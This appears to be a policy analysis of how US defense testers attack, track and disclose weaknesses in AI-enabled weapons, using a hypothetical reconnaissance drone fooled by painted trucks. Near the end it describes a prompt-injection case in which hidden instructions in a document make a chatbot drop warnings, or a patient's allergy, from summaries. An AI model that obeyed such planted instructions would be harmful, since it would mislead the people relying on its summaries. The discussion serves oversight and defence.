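The gap matters most in the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, Military Times reported. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on such programs. Action officers feared that the services might use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The number of efforts left off the list may grow, because the department has increased its use of the middle tier, according to GAO's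 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

Systems off the list may still be attacked in tests, since the services have their own test agencies and Manual 5000.99 applies beyond the list. But the operational test office doesn't have to approve those programs' test plans, so an omitted attack is less likely to draw an outside objection. GAO asked whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programs. The published figures don't show how many of the roughly 95 efforts outside the list had an adversarial assessment.

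#### How much the audit proves

GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case in which troops received a faulty weapon because of reduced oversight. Much of its evidence about the effects comes from employees whose office had been cut. They are well placed to know whether they can cover their programs, but they aren't neutral.

DOT&E's annual report gives an example from outside those interviews. In June and July 2025, testers ran the initial operational test of the medical applications for recording patient care. DOT&E commented on early drafts of the test plan, but because of "personnel constraints" after the restructuring it neither approved the final version nor observed the test. The separate cyber tests of the medical software, including the red team's attack, still went ahead under a plan the office had approved.

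The adequacy figures for fiscal 2025 are also inconclusive. They were similar to those of earlier years, but the cuts came only four months before the year ended, and some evaluations covered tests held before the cuts. Figures for fiscal 2026 would be more informative, especially if DOT&E published them separately for programs whose action officers had changed.

### Whether earlier tests can replace later ones

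The department's leaders see delay as a danger in itself. When Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of acquisition in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because troops who wait two years for a better drone must fight with the old one. A final test that delays fielding but finds little that earlier tests missed may do more harm than good.

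DOT&E also wants earlier testing. It proposes to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from all three, as well as from security authorizations and early use by troops. Testers could then find cyber weaknesses while they are much cheaper to repair. The office plans to overhaul its policies and manuals to match, so the binding rules on attacking AI systems in tests could change.

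GAO's December 2025 audit of test policy supports the department's aim of testing early. It treats involving testers early and testing repeatedly as leading practices in product development. But GAO found that the department's policies for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most weapons spending, largely omitted these practices. GAO reports that the department agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

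Some programs also show the benefits of early testing. EA-37B testers combined developmental and operational testing in ten phases over nearly two years and finished before the planned full-fielding decision. Missile defense testers held a preliminary event before a series of ground tests and found many integration problems. Early assessments of the medical applications found that patient data did not pass reliably from one application to another. Most of these examples concern performance rather than enemy attack. A more relevant example is the Joint Fires Network, where early cyber assessments let developers begin repairs.

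The case for dropping the later test is weaker. DOT&E itself lists a lack of operational context in developmental testing among the limitations of the tests it reviewed. In fiscal 2025, the Air Force tried to collect operational test data on the F-15EX during a large exercise, but the conditions were too unrepresentative for the data to be usable. Combining tests also doesn't ensure they finish on time. The Air Force planned to combine the KC-46A's remaining operational tests with developmental ones, but the operational tests were still unfinished in March 2026.

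Retraining an AI model can also make early test results out of date. Suppose a red team attacks the drone's vision model in month 10 and the supplier retrains it in month 30. The program would have had 20 months to fix any weak password or poor data check the first test exposed, but it would need to repeat the painted-pattern attack on the version troops will use.

Integrated testing also needs people to join programs early and judge which data they can reuse. The department has asked the operational test office (DOT&E) to do more of this work with far fewer staff. DOT&E hopes that shared data and better digital tools will help. These may save time on analysis, but an official still has to notice when a contractor's test excluded a network or gave the defenders advance warning.

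No published comparison appears to show that programs with integrated adversarial testing field systems with fewer serious weaknesses than programs with a separate final assessment. A fair comparison would need to match programs by type and complexity, since simple systems are easier both to test early and to secure. Until such evidence exists, the record supports adding early attacks while keeping the final one on the production version.

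### What the public record contains on AI

Neither DOT&E's fiscal 2025 totals nor the staffing and oversight figures that GAO published in June 2026 include a count of AI-enabled systems that faced adversarial testing. DOT&E's totals also don't show how many of the 87 approved test plans included the poisoning, evasion and extraction attacks that Manual 5000.101 requires. The manual took effect in December 2024, so many of the tests reported in fiscal 2025 will have followed plans written before it.

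The most directly relevant document is a report the Senate Armed Services Committee requested on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability." In its list of congressional work for fiscal 2025, DOT&E marks the report as complete and lists itself as the responsible office. The text does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the report describes actual attacks, plans for future tests or a shortage of testers.

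Elsewhere in the annual report, DOT&E's comments on AI concern resources the department still needs. It wants more staff skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It recommends a simulated range where testers can run an autonomous system's actual software or hardware in realistic conditions. It also calls for investment in imitating enemy systems that use AI. These requests suggest the department cannot yet test AI as thoroughly as its rules require, although they don't show how many programs have gone without a test.

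Researchers are working on ways to plan such tests. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* proposes examining whether an AI-enabled system can resist an attack, absorb its effects, recover and adapt. For the drone, testers would measure how many trucks the model misses and examine how the crew continues the search after the misses begin. The framework could help a program decide what to test early, but it doesn't show that acquisition programs have run these tests.

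A useful public count would need a definition of an AI-enabled system, since a missile warning receiver with one small classifier is very different from a vehicle that drives itself. It would also need a definition of an attack on the AI, since a red team may break into an aircraft's maintenance network without touching its trained model.

With those definitions settled, DOT&E could publish the number of covered systems, how many had faced each required kind of attack, and how many of the attacks came before a production or fielding decision. These totals need not identify a weapon or describe a weakness. The office could collect much of this information when it approves the test plans of programs on its list, as it already does. The services would have to supply the figures for the middle-tier programs outside the list.

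## What happens to the findings

An attack that exposes a weakness before the production decision is useful only if someone acts on the result. Suppose the army tests its reconnaissance drone against trucks painted with the red team's pattern. The model finds 40 of 100 trucks, compared with 95 in ordinary tests, and the soldier at the ground station overlooks most of the 60 it misses. The red team can report this, but it has no power to repair the model or stop the purchase.

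### From the report to a decision

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), Manual 5000.103, requires programs to track every cyber deficiency in the Joint Deficiency Reporting System or a similar database. The test report should give the system's version and configuration, the attack technique, evidence that the attack worked, and its effect on the mission. With those details, the supplier's engineers should be able to reproduce the failure.

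Reviewers can also decide that a finding is not a deficiency, in which case the program tracks it in a database that supports security authorizations. The finding about the painted pattern could be recorded there if the drone's requirements never mentioned deceptive paint, because the supplier could argue that the drone met its specification.

The services commonly sort deficiency reports into two categories. Category I covers faults that could cause death, severe injury or major damage, or that critically restrict a unit's readiness for combat. Category II covers less serious faults. The department's technical security guides use three categories, based on how directly a weakness exposes the system. Manual 5000.103 requires each test plan to describe how the team will determine severity, so anyone comparing two reports should check that they use the same scale.

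Rating each fault separately can also understate the danger. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes "vulnerability chaining," in which attackers combine weaknesses that might be low or moderate risks on their own. The drone's painted pattern and the factory password on its maintenance laptop might both rate as Category II. But an intruder who used the laptop to steal the model could design a much better pattern. The Department of War manual therefore has testers assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once.

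If a finding comes from the government's acceptance tests, the test team recommends whether to accept the product or return it to the supplier, and the program manager decides. The contract should already require the supplier to repair the product and provide test evidence that the repairs work.

When the program can't repair a weakness immediately, it adds the weakness to a plan of action and milestones, which lists the person responsible, the resources needed and a completion date for each open weakness. The plan makes weaknesses harder to forget, but repairs can still miss their completion dates. Once the supplier delivers a repair, testers repeat the attack and run regression tests, which check that the repair hasn't opened a new route for attackers.

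### Repaired, mitigated, waived or accepted

A database may show a finding as closed even though the weakness remains. For the drone, "closed" could describe any of these outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired flaw | The supplier retrained the model, and the red team's attacks on the new version failed | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Temporary mitigation | Crews check the video themselves wherever they expect painted trucks | The model's weakness, and the chance that tired crews stop checking |
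| Waived test | An official let the program skip the evasion test | Any weakness the test would have found |
| Waived requirement | An official lowered the minimum for painted trucks from 80 in 100 to 40 | The model's weakness, although the drone now meets its requirement |
| Accepted risk | An authorized official fielded the drone knowing the test result | The model's weakness, with a record of who accepted it and why |

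A waived test deserves particular suspicion because it leaves no finding to follow up. The manual limits this problem in developmental testing by requiring testers to record every departure from the approved plan and the reason for it. It also requires later plans to include any component or function that earlier tests missed or deferred. An official who waives the drone's evasion test could therefore be postponing it, as long as someone checks that the next plan includes it.

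#### Who can sign for the risk

The milestone decision authority decides whether to buy the drone, and an authorizing official decides whether its ground station may join military networks. The authorizing official formally takes responsibility for the security risk of running a system, and can grant an authority to operate, attach conditions to it, or permit operation only for testing. The Department of War requires program managers to give this official all current cyber developmental test results for every decision on authority to operate.

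An authority to operate covers the system's security, not the model's ability to find trucks. The authorizing official might reasonably approve a well-protected ground station and leave the painted pattern to the milestone decision authority. If each official assumes the other has dealt with the pattern, nobody will have accepted that risk. The program can prevent this by naming one official responsible for each open finding.

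Officials outside the program can also intervene. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets a four-member committee, which includes the department's chief information officer, order an agency to protect a national security system from a known or reasonably suspected vulnerability. The director of the National Security Agency can issue emergency directives when the threat is substantial, even for a system that a contractor runs for an agency. By law, national security systems include equipment that is integral to a weapon.

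Those powers could force a program to deal with the laptop's password. They might not cover the painted pattern, because the memorandum concerns information security and the pattern doesn't involve breaking into anything. The White House also requires that measures implementing the memorandum not impede the department's activities, so a program could cite an urgent mission to justify keeping a system running.

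### What the public record shows about repairs

In one test report that GAO reviewed for its 2018 audit, a program had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution, but that contractor error had kept it from being put in place.

GAO's example, in which 1 of 20 cyber flaws had been repaired, is too limited to show how often programs repair such flaws. GAO chose it as an illustration, and it concerns one unnamed system from an audit of tests held between 2012 and 2017. For 1 repair in 20, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 25 percent, but it assumes that the repairs succeeded or failed independently. The 19 open flaws could instead have a single cause, such as the contractor failing to install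 an update that contained most of the fixes. GAO also mentions a test in which the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities from earlier assessments, but that case can't provide a repair rate because GAO doesn't give the total number found earlier.

The example shows that a program can have a fix for a flaw and still deliver equipment with that flaw. Testers should therefore check the equipment that troops will receive rather than rely on an engineer's statement that a fix exists.

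Programs can also have good reasons for slow repairs. Officials from one program told GAO they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. An untested patch to an aircraft or missile could be more dangerous than the flaw it was meant to fix. Some deployed weapons also receive patches only when they return to certain locations.

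#### Inspectors general

Auditors have published larger counts, but these are counts of audit recommendations, and a single recommendation may cover many flaws or only an outdated document. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General reported that 330 of 530 cybersecurity recommendations were still open on 30 September 2019. In its next summary, it reported that 459 of 656 were open as of August 2020. In both years, the oldest open recommendations dated from 2011.

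The share of recommendations closed fell from 38 to 30 percent, but work may not have slowed. The second total probably included the 330 still open from the first, along with newer recommendations that offices had had little time to address.

The Defense Department inspector general's 2020 follow-up audit examined what parts of the department did about weaknesses that red teams had found. The audit's public page lists four recommendations as open. Under one, US Southern Command would rank the risk of every unmitigated vulnerability from red-team reports and adversarial assessments. The command would act immediately on the high-risk ones and put any it can't immediately mitigate on an approved plan of action. The other three concern the number, training and tools of the red teams.

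The page is undated and may not reflect recent work. Southern Command is also a headquarters rather than a weapons program. Still, the recommendation suggests that in 2020 a major command had red-team findings but no adequate plan for dealing with them.

#### The Strategic Cybersecurity Program

Congress has set up a more systematic way to track repairs for the most important missions. The Strategic Cybersecurity Program covers nuclear deterrence and strike, selected long-range conventional strikes, offensive cyber operations and homeland missile defense, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. A program office at the National Security Agency assesses each mission from end to end, ranks the vulnerabilities and helps the responsible organizations fix them. It also reviews acquisition and engineering plans for relevant new systems before Milestone B.

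One separate office under the Secretary of Defense must record and monitor the repairs, even when several services own parts of the same mission. It must report to the defense committees of Congress by 31 December each year. The law does not require the office to publish a repair rate, and none appears to be public. The reconnaissance drone would probably fall outside the program unless it supported one of the four missions.

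In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Army proposed to shift money from new assessments of weaknesses to coordinating repairs, including those that result from the Strategic Cybersecurity Program, according to HigherGov's summary. The Army requested $6.4 million for this budget line, down from $10.1 million in fiscal 2025, and proposed to end funding for its acquisition red team.

The Army's plans included sending software updates to deployed weapons electronically and covering compliance in units' readiness reports. Faster updates would help with the delays that GAO described. Fixing known faults before paying to find more is sensible, but each repair needs a retest, and losing a red team could make retests harder to arrange. A budget request describes plans, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses the Army has repaired.

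#### Repeated warnings

Warnings that recur in test reports are another sign of unfinished work. The operational test office's repeated warnings about red-team shortages and about cyber attacks on missile defense mostly concern gaps in testing, so they don't show whether programs repaired the flaws that testers found. If nobody has retested a weapon, the office might also repeat a warning about a fault that the supplier has already fixed.

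DOT&E plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems, so that programs can find and mitigate operational deficiencies earlier. If the diagnostics also recorded which software version each weapon was running, auditors could see whether a fix had reached the troops.

### How findings change requirements and later tests

A weakness can recur in the next weapon if the military repairs it in this one but leaves the requirements unchanged. GAO's 2018 audit describes how this happened with cybersecurity. A weapon's design is driven by its key performance parameters, the most important capabilities it must have. Until a few years before the audit, the Defense Department's main requirements policy did not call for programs to include cyber survivability in these parameters. Test officials told GAO that before about 2014, program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments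 because they had no cyber requirements to meet.

The department revised its requirements manual in 2015 to include cybersecurity. Programs came to need a cyber survivability endorsement, a review of how well a proposed weapon's survivability requirement addresses cyber attack. The endorsement was part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process joint military leaders used to approve requirements.

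#### The 2025 reforms

On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered the department to abolish JCIDS within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported that the order returned requirements-setting to the individual services and told the joint council to rank key operational problems each year. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform*, officials would also remove references to JCIDS from existing policy. The Department of War issued a further memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), on 7 November.

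Hegseth's order ended the process behind the endorsement but may not have ended the requirement. An undated public page from the Department of War still offers programs help with the endorsement as part of the survivability parameter. The page uses the department's new name, so someone wrote or revised it after 5 September 2025. That was after the order but possibly within the 120-day transition, so the page is weak evidence that the endorsement is still compulsory.

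Manual 5000.103 requires cyber developmental testing of all systems, regardless of the endorsement. But a service could write a requirement too vague for testers to measure, with no joint reviewers to object. For the drone, the army would be wise to put its own measurable requirement in both the requirements document and the contract, whatever happens to the endorsement.

#### Contracts, tactics and the next test

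The painted-pattern finding could also lead the army to add a repair clause to its next contract. Crews could learn to make a second pass from another angle, in case the pattern works from only one side.

When a program can't repair a cyber weakness, the Department of War has testers identify signs of an attack that operators and defenders can watch for. The next mission-based risk assessment also uses the plan of action, so the drone's testers would consider the painted pattern again for each new model.

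### Four responses to the painted pattern

The army can retrain the drone's model, add a sensor, restrict how crews use the drone, or accept the risk. The figures in this comparison are invented.

| Response | Benefit | Drawback | Needed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | It finds 80 of 100 painted trucks | It may miss vehicles it used to find | Repeat of the ordinary and adversarial tests |
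| Add a thermal camera | The two cameras together miss only 12 of 100 painted trucks, if their errors are unrelated | Extra weight, power and cost, and a second sensor to deceive | Flight tests with attacks on both cameras |
| Restrict use | Crews never treat a road as clear because of the drone's report alone | Slower missions, and more work for scouts | An exercise to see whether crews follow the rule |
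| Accept the risk | Troops get the drone immediately | The enemy can still hide trucks | A signed decision, a review date and a warning to crews |

A restriction is the best first step because it takes effect immediately and doesn't alter the model. It also protects crews against patterns nobody has found yet. But it relies on people following a rule under pressure, so the army shouldn't treat it as a permanent fix.

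An obvious repair is for the supplier to add pictures of painted trucks to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining can also change the model's answers on other vehicles, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for many kinds of picture.

An overall accuracy score can hide these changes. Suppose the old model found 950 of 1,000 unpainted vehicles and the retrained one finds 945, a seemingly trivial loss. A picture-by-picture comparison might show that the new model finds 30 vehicles the old one missed but misses 35 that the old one found. If the old model found all 50 missile launchers in the set, and 25 of the 35 new misses are launchers, the drone now misses half the launchers.

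The retrained model might also learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a truck. An enemy could then paint the pattern on sheds and flood the crew with false detections. A test that used only painted trucks would miss this problem, and the model might even score very well.

The retest should include ordinary vehicles, with separate scores for the most important types, and scenes with the adversarial pattern but no vehicle. The red team also needs time to design new patterns against the retrained model, since retraining may have removed one weakness and created another.

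A thermal camera avoids some of these problems because the original model can stay as it is. But software still has to combine the two cameras' detections, and an enemy may respond with nets or heated decoys. The army could restrict use now, retrain for the next release, and buy the camera only if new patterns still defeat the retrained model.

### Accepting risk when the need is urgent

Waiting for a repair can lead to deaths if troops have nothing better to use in the meantime. Suppose scouts on foot find 60 of 100 vehicles, painted or not. If the enemy paints a share *q* of its vehicles, the drone finds 95 − 55*q* of every 100. The drone finds more than the scouts as long as the enemy paints fewer than about 64 percent of its vehicles. An enemy that hasn't discovered the pattern may paint none, so fielding the drone now could be the right decision despite a serious known weakness.

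That argument holds only if crews know about the weakness and the army reviews its decision as the enemy learns. A false report that a road is clear could lead uninformed crews to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Department of War includes plans for repairs, regression tests and continued testing among the activities for urgent programs, so a program that fields a system quickly still has a framework for revisiting its known flaws.

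Letting the program decide alone that a risk is acceptable is harder to defend. A repair counts against the manager's budget and schedule, while the soldiers using the drone suffer most if the decision is wrong. Program staff may also misjudge the danger in good faith. Several program officials told GAO that weapons were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct connection to the internet. GAO pointed out that attackers could also get in through radio and radar receivers.

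Consolidating authority could make independent judgment harder. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* allows one director, in coordination with the heads of other organizations, to take control of their staff who work on unmanned systems. The director may also contribute to these staff members' performance evaluations. If those staff included testers or security assessors, they would be reporting faults to someone who could affect their careers.

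Giving the decision to testers alone would create the opposite problem, because they don't bear the consequences of delay. Defense safety rules offer a useful compromise. They have traditionally let program managers accept low and medium safety risks but left serious and high ones to more senior acquisition officials, with formal agreement from a user representative.

The army could handle the painted pattern in the same way. The testers would describe the weakness, the program would estimate the time and cost of a repair, and the commander whose troops need the drone would state whether the troops could work around the weakness. A senior official outside the program would then sign the decision, which could expire after six months, or sooner if troops see a painted vehicle.

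## Classification and disclosure of vulnerabilities

The official who accepts the risk of the drone's painted-pattern weakness has to know about it, as do the engineers who must repair it and the crews who must work around it. But each additional person who knows makes it slightly more likely that the enemy will learn which pattern to paint. The military uses three main controls to limit the risk of a leak.

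A security classification guide lists facts about a program and assigns each a classification level. For the drone, it might leave the existence of the vision model unclassified but make the pattern and its attack success rate Secret. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is less sensitive than classified material, but its holders must still protect it and limit who receives it. Access also requires a need to know, so an officer with a Secret clearance may read the drone's test report only if their duties require it.

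SABER, DARPA's program to build an AI red team, is a rare public example of these controls in AI testing. DARPA told bidders that the program had its own classification guide, that every test event would be treated as controlled unclassified information (CUI) or higher, and that attack techniques classified above Secret were out of scope. It expected that companies could do much of the research between events at the unclassified level. A company might therefore publish a general method in a journal after DARPA's review, but not the method's success rate against a particular vehicle.

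### Who can learn of a weakness

People need different amounts of information about the painted pattern, and they get it by different routes.

| Who | What they need | Likely route, and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Program office | Enough detail to repeat the attack | Test report and deficiency database |
| Supplier | The pattern, model version and test conditions | The contract, if the supplier has cleared staff and secure storage |
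| Crews | When to distrust the drone, and what to do instead | Warnings and training, which must be at a level that crews can read |
| Other programs with the same model | Whether their version also fails | Personal contacts or a shared database, if security rules allow |
| Allies with the same drone | A warning and the repaired model | A government decision to release the information |
| Congress | How serious the weakness is, and whether anyone is repairing it | Reports and committee requests |
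| The public | Whether the drone works, and who accepted the risk | Material free of classification and other controls |

Congress has the strongest legal claim to information about operational testing. Govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the director of the operational test office to comply with any congressional committee's request for it. The services must promptly report their operational test results to the director, who can see any department records the job requires. For major programs, the director must also ensure that safety concerns from operational tests reach the program manager in time to influence decisions. These provisions don't require anyone to warn another program that uses the same model.

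Secrecy can also undermine a temporary fix. If the warning about painted trucks is classified Secret, a drone operator without a clearance can't read it. The army could instead issue an unclassified rule that restricts the drone's use without explaining why, but crews under pressure may be more willing to break a rule if they don't know its purpose.

### The F-22A entry

The fiscal 2025 annual report of DOT&E, the operational test office, shows how officials divide findings between public and classified documents. Its entry on the F-22A fighter covers a software release called R3, on which DOT&E issued a classified report in February 2025. The entry doesn't mention AI, but AI programs will also have to test frequent releases.

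| Question about R3 | What the public entry contains | What DOT&E left to the classified report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the aircraft carry out its missions? | No judgment, because it lacked the instruments to score simulated combat accurately | No judgment there either |
| Is it reliable and maintainable enough? | Not suitable: hardware reliability improved, but the Air Force needs Lockheed Martin staff to diagnose failures | Further details |
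| Can it withstand cyber attack? | The components assessed: a transponder that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Link 16 data link | The findings |
| Can it withstand enemy fire? | The parts assessed: new fuel tanks, pylons and a sensor pod | The findings |

DOT&E considered the testing adequate to determine survivability, so it presumably reached a judgment, but the entry doesn't state it. Nor does the entry say how many cyber weaknesses testers found, if any. Withholding that is reasonable, since knowing about a flaw in the transponder or data link could help an enemy in combat. The maintenance problem and the missing instruments are embarrassing for the Air Force but much less useful to an attacker.

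Cyber test results are sometimes made public. In the same annual report, DOT&E disclosed that the Army had fixed the cyber weaknesses testers found in its personnel system, and that cyber tests of a glide bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb II, had been inadequate, partly because the test article didn't represent the production version. Officials could similarly confirm that testers had attacked the drone's vision model, while keeping the success rate in a classified report.

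### How much the test office has published since 2020

The level of detail in these reports has depended on policy as well as on how sensitive the findings were. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report was public. In December 2021, the office's acting head, Raymond O'Toole, announced that the next edition would have a public version and a CUI version for Congress and the department, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021).

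The public version for fiscal 2021 omitted information on 22 programs. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* (2022) found that some entries that had previously described a weapon's faults now only listed test events. The F-22's suitability problems and some details of shortfalls in the department's cyber testing facilities appeared only in the CUI version. DOT&E summarized the F-22 problems publicly four years later.

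O'Toole argued that some unclassified information "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands." That concern is legitimate, because many individually harmless details can add up to a useful picture of a weapon. But his approach was weak because he let the services decide what counted as CUI in reports about their own programs. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that officials would abuse the restriction to hide failures, and R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter to Director Guertin on Annual Report* (2022) urged the office to put all unclassified information back in the public version. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, soon obtained the CUI version, and Inside Defense made it available.

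In December 2022, Congress began requiring the director to accompany any classified or CUI report to Congress with a version that needs no safeguarding or dissemination controls. The following month, DOT&E returned to a single public report. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) quoted the new director, Nickolas Guertin, defending the earlier arrangement as more transparent towards Congress and the department. The new report again described problems in detail, including doubts about whether a hypersonic missile could survive a cyber attack.

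The amended law guarantees a version of the annual report without controls but doesn't specify how much detail it must contain, so the thin public report for fiscal 2021 might have satisfied it. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* shows no change to this provision when Congress revised the statute in December 2025. But Congress ordered DOT&E to assess three named efforts in its annual report, including the Joint Fires Network, and it could require an assessment of particular AI systems in the same way.

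### Reports from outside researchers

The department also learns of flaws from outside researchers through its standing Vulnerability Disclosure Program, which grew out of the Hack the Pentagon bounty. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives a figure of 58,436, apparently the number of vulnerabilities since the program's launch. That total doesn't show how many were serious or remain open. The center, which runs the program, has also taken over Hack the Pentagon and has sought money for it in the fiscal 2028 budget cycle.

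The center includes weapons systems among the things the program helps protect on the department's networks. This is weak evidence that volunteers are permitted to attack a weapon, and few of them could get near one anyway. A researcher would be far more likely to find a flaw in a website connected with a weapons program.

The center's description covers "cyber-based vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention the behavior of AI models. A flaw that let a researcher read another user's files through a military chatbot would be a conventional security flaw. It's less clear how the program would handle a report that a printed pattern hides trucks from a vision model, because that failure doesn't involve unauthorized access. The department could resolve this by listing model behavior in the program's scope and employing people who can reproduce such failures.

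### Sharing flaws among programs and suppliers

Once one program has confirmed a weakness, others need to find out whether they share it. The Cyber Crime Center does this for ordinary software. After attackers exploited a flaw in VMware products in 2025, its staff began searching for affected military systems whenever they learned of active attacks. Doing the same for AI would require an inventory of which programs use which base model, including models that suppliers have retrained or renamed.

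The center also runs an information-sharing service for defense contractors. A standard contract clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents that affect their unclassified networks or CUI. In 2025, the service produced 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators, which are technical signs of an attack. The service is now building an automated feed on MISP, a platform that already carries the ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI.

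These services weren't designed to handle flaws that testers find in a model. If a red team fools the drone indoors, the supplier has suffered no intrusion, so it may have no incident to report. The finding is also harder to share automatically than a malicious web address, because the recipient needs the model version, its settings, the altered input and the success rate. Other programs can learn from ATLAS that a technique exists, but not that a particular military model is vulnerable to it. There appears to be no public evidence of a dedicated channel for military programs and model suppliers to exchange confirmed AI flaws.

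### When civilians use the same model

Military testers attacking a language model in the department's chatbot portal might find that hidden instructions in a document can make the model leave warnings out of its summaries. If the supplier also sells a closely related model to hospitals, the same trick could remove a drug allergy from a patient's summary.

The testers first need to know where the flaw comes from. If it comes from the military version's settings or connections, civilians may not be affected. If it comes from the base model, the commercial product should have it too. The testers can check the commercial product with an invented, unclassified document, taking care not to send anything from the military test to a commercial service.

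The case for secrecy is that an enemy could use the flaw against military staff before the supplier repairs it. Intelligence agencies may also want to keep a flaw that works against an enemy using the same model. But secrecy protects a widely used product less well than it protects a unique weapon. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw each month, the chance that someone will find it within a year is 46 percent. Meanwhile, hospitals that use the same model would go on using it while the government knew it was unsafe.

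Telling the supplier privately is usually the best first step, because only the supplier can repair the base model for everyone. The supplier needs the model version and a sample document, but it doesn't need to know which military unit was using the chatbot or why. The testers could therefore write an unclassified report for the supplier and describe the military consequences in a separate classified one.

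A supplier told privately of a vulnerability may delay an expensive repair or play down the danger to its customers, so the government should set a deadline for a public warning. The warning could leave out the hidden instructions and advise hospitals to check summaries against the original records. Full technical details could follow once a repair is in place, so that other developers can test their own models.

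#### Which rules apply

The rules cover parts of this case, but none clearly settles it. Classification rules prevent testers from giving secret findings to people without clearances, and the supplier's contract may restrict what the government can publish about its product. The presidential memorandum on national security systems lets officials order repairs to military systems, but it does not cover hospitals' systems. The contractor reporting clause and the disclosure program both bring information into the department, whereas here the department would have to send it out.

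The closest fit for flaws in military AI is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Federal agencies use it to weigh whether to tell a supplier about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. The charter was written for hardware and software flaws, and it's uncertain whether a document that misleads a language model would qualify. No public rule appears to set a deadline for a military program to warn civilians who use the same model about a flaw. A program could avoid some of the uncertainty by agreeing in its contract on who may report a shared flaw, to whom, and how soon.

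### How secrecy distorts the public record

Officials have the most reason to withhold serious weaknesses, so published results can make systems look safer than they are. Suppose testers attack 100 systems and 40 fail. If officials publish 90 percent of the passes and 20 percent of the failures, the public sees 54 passes and 8 failures, a failure rate of 13 percent instead of 40.

Public information can also make systems look worse than they are, because auditors and journalists look for failures and an uneventful test rarely makes news. DOT&E publicly rated the F-22A's software release unsuitable but withheld its findings on cyber survivability, which could have been favorable. The classification of a report is therefore not evidence that it describes a serious failure.

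A system may have been attacked in testing, and may have failed, without any public record of it. The oversight list can include highly classified programs, whose tests may never appear in a public summary. Even a complete record of SABER's experiments would omit attacks classified above Secret, which may include some of the most capable ones.

The F-22A entry at least shows that testers examined the aircraft's cyber defenses and that a classified report exists, so a congressional committee knows what to request. A cheap drone with an off-the-shelf AI model may have no entry if it is not on the oversight list, and outsiders may not know that a report exists.
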